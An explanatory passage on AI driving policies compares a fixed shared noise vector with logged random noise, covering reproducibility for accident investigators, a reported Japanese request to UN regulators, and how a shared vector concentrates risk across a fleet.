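The main argument for this is that assessors could reproduce what they see. A failed test would fail again with the same input, and any difference after an update would come from the update. In October 2026, Japan asked UN negotiators to consider specific requirements for cars that drive with a single AI model. According to the GlobalAutoRegs summary, Japan's concerns included poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. Such models have these problems in general, but random noise makes both worse if nobody records it.

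Recording the noise solves much of the reproducibility problem, even if the noise varies between runs. With a complete log, investigators can replay a sampled action as exactly as a deterministic one. A repeated test on a real road can still end differently with either kind of policy, because the cameras won't record exactly the same scene twice.

A constant vector removes the need for repeated draws within each scene, but it doesn't reduce the number of scenes the auditor has to test, because the upper limit on the unsafe rate still depends on the number of independent scenes.

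Using one fixed noise vector across a fleet also concentrates the risk. Suppose 1,000 cars meet nearly the same scene, and 1% of noise vectors lead to an unsafe action there. If each car draws its own vector, about ten cars act unsafely. If all the cars share one vector chosen at random, there is a 99% chance that none does and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten either way, but with a fixed shared vector, no car can avoid the unsafe action by drawing again.

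A developer can improve these odds by testing many vectors, keeping a safe one, and confirming that it stays safe in new scenes. Such testing is most convincing in a factory cell where the same few parts always arrive in the same places, because the auditor can test nearly every arrangement. A car on public roads encounters too many scenes for that, so random noise with a complete log is usually better.
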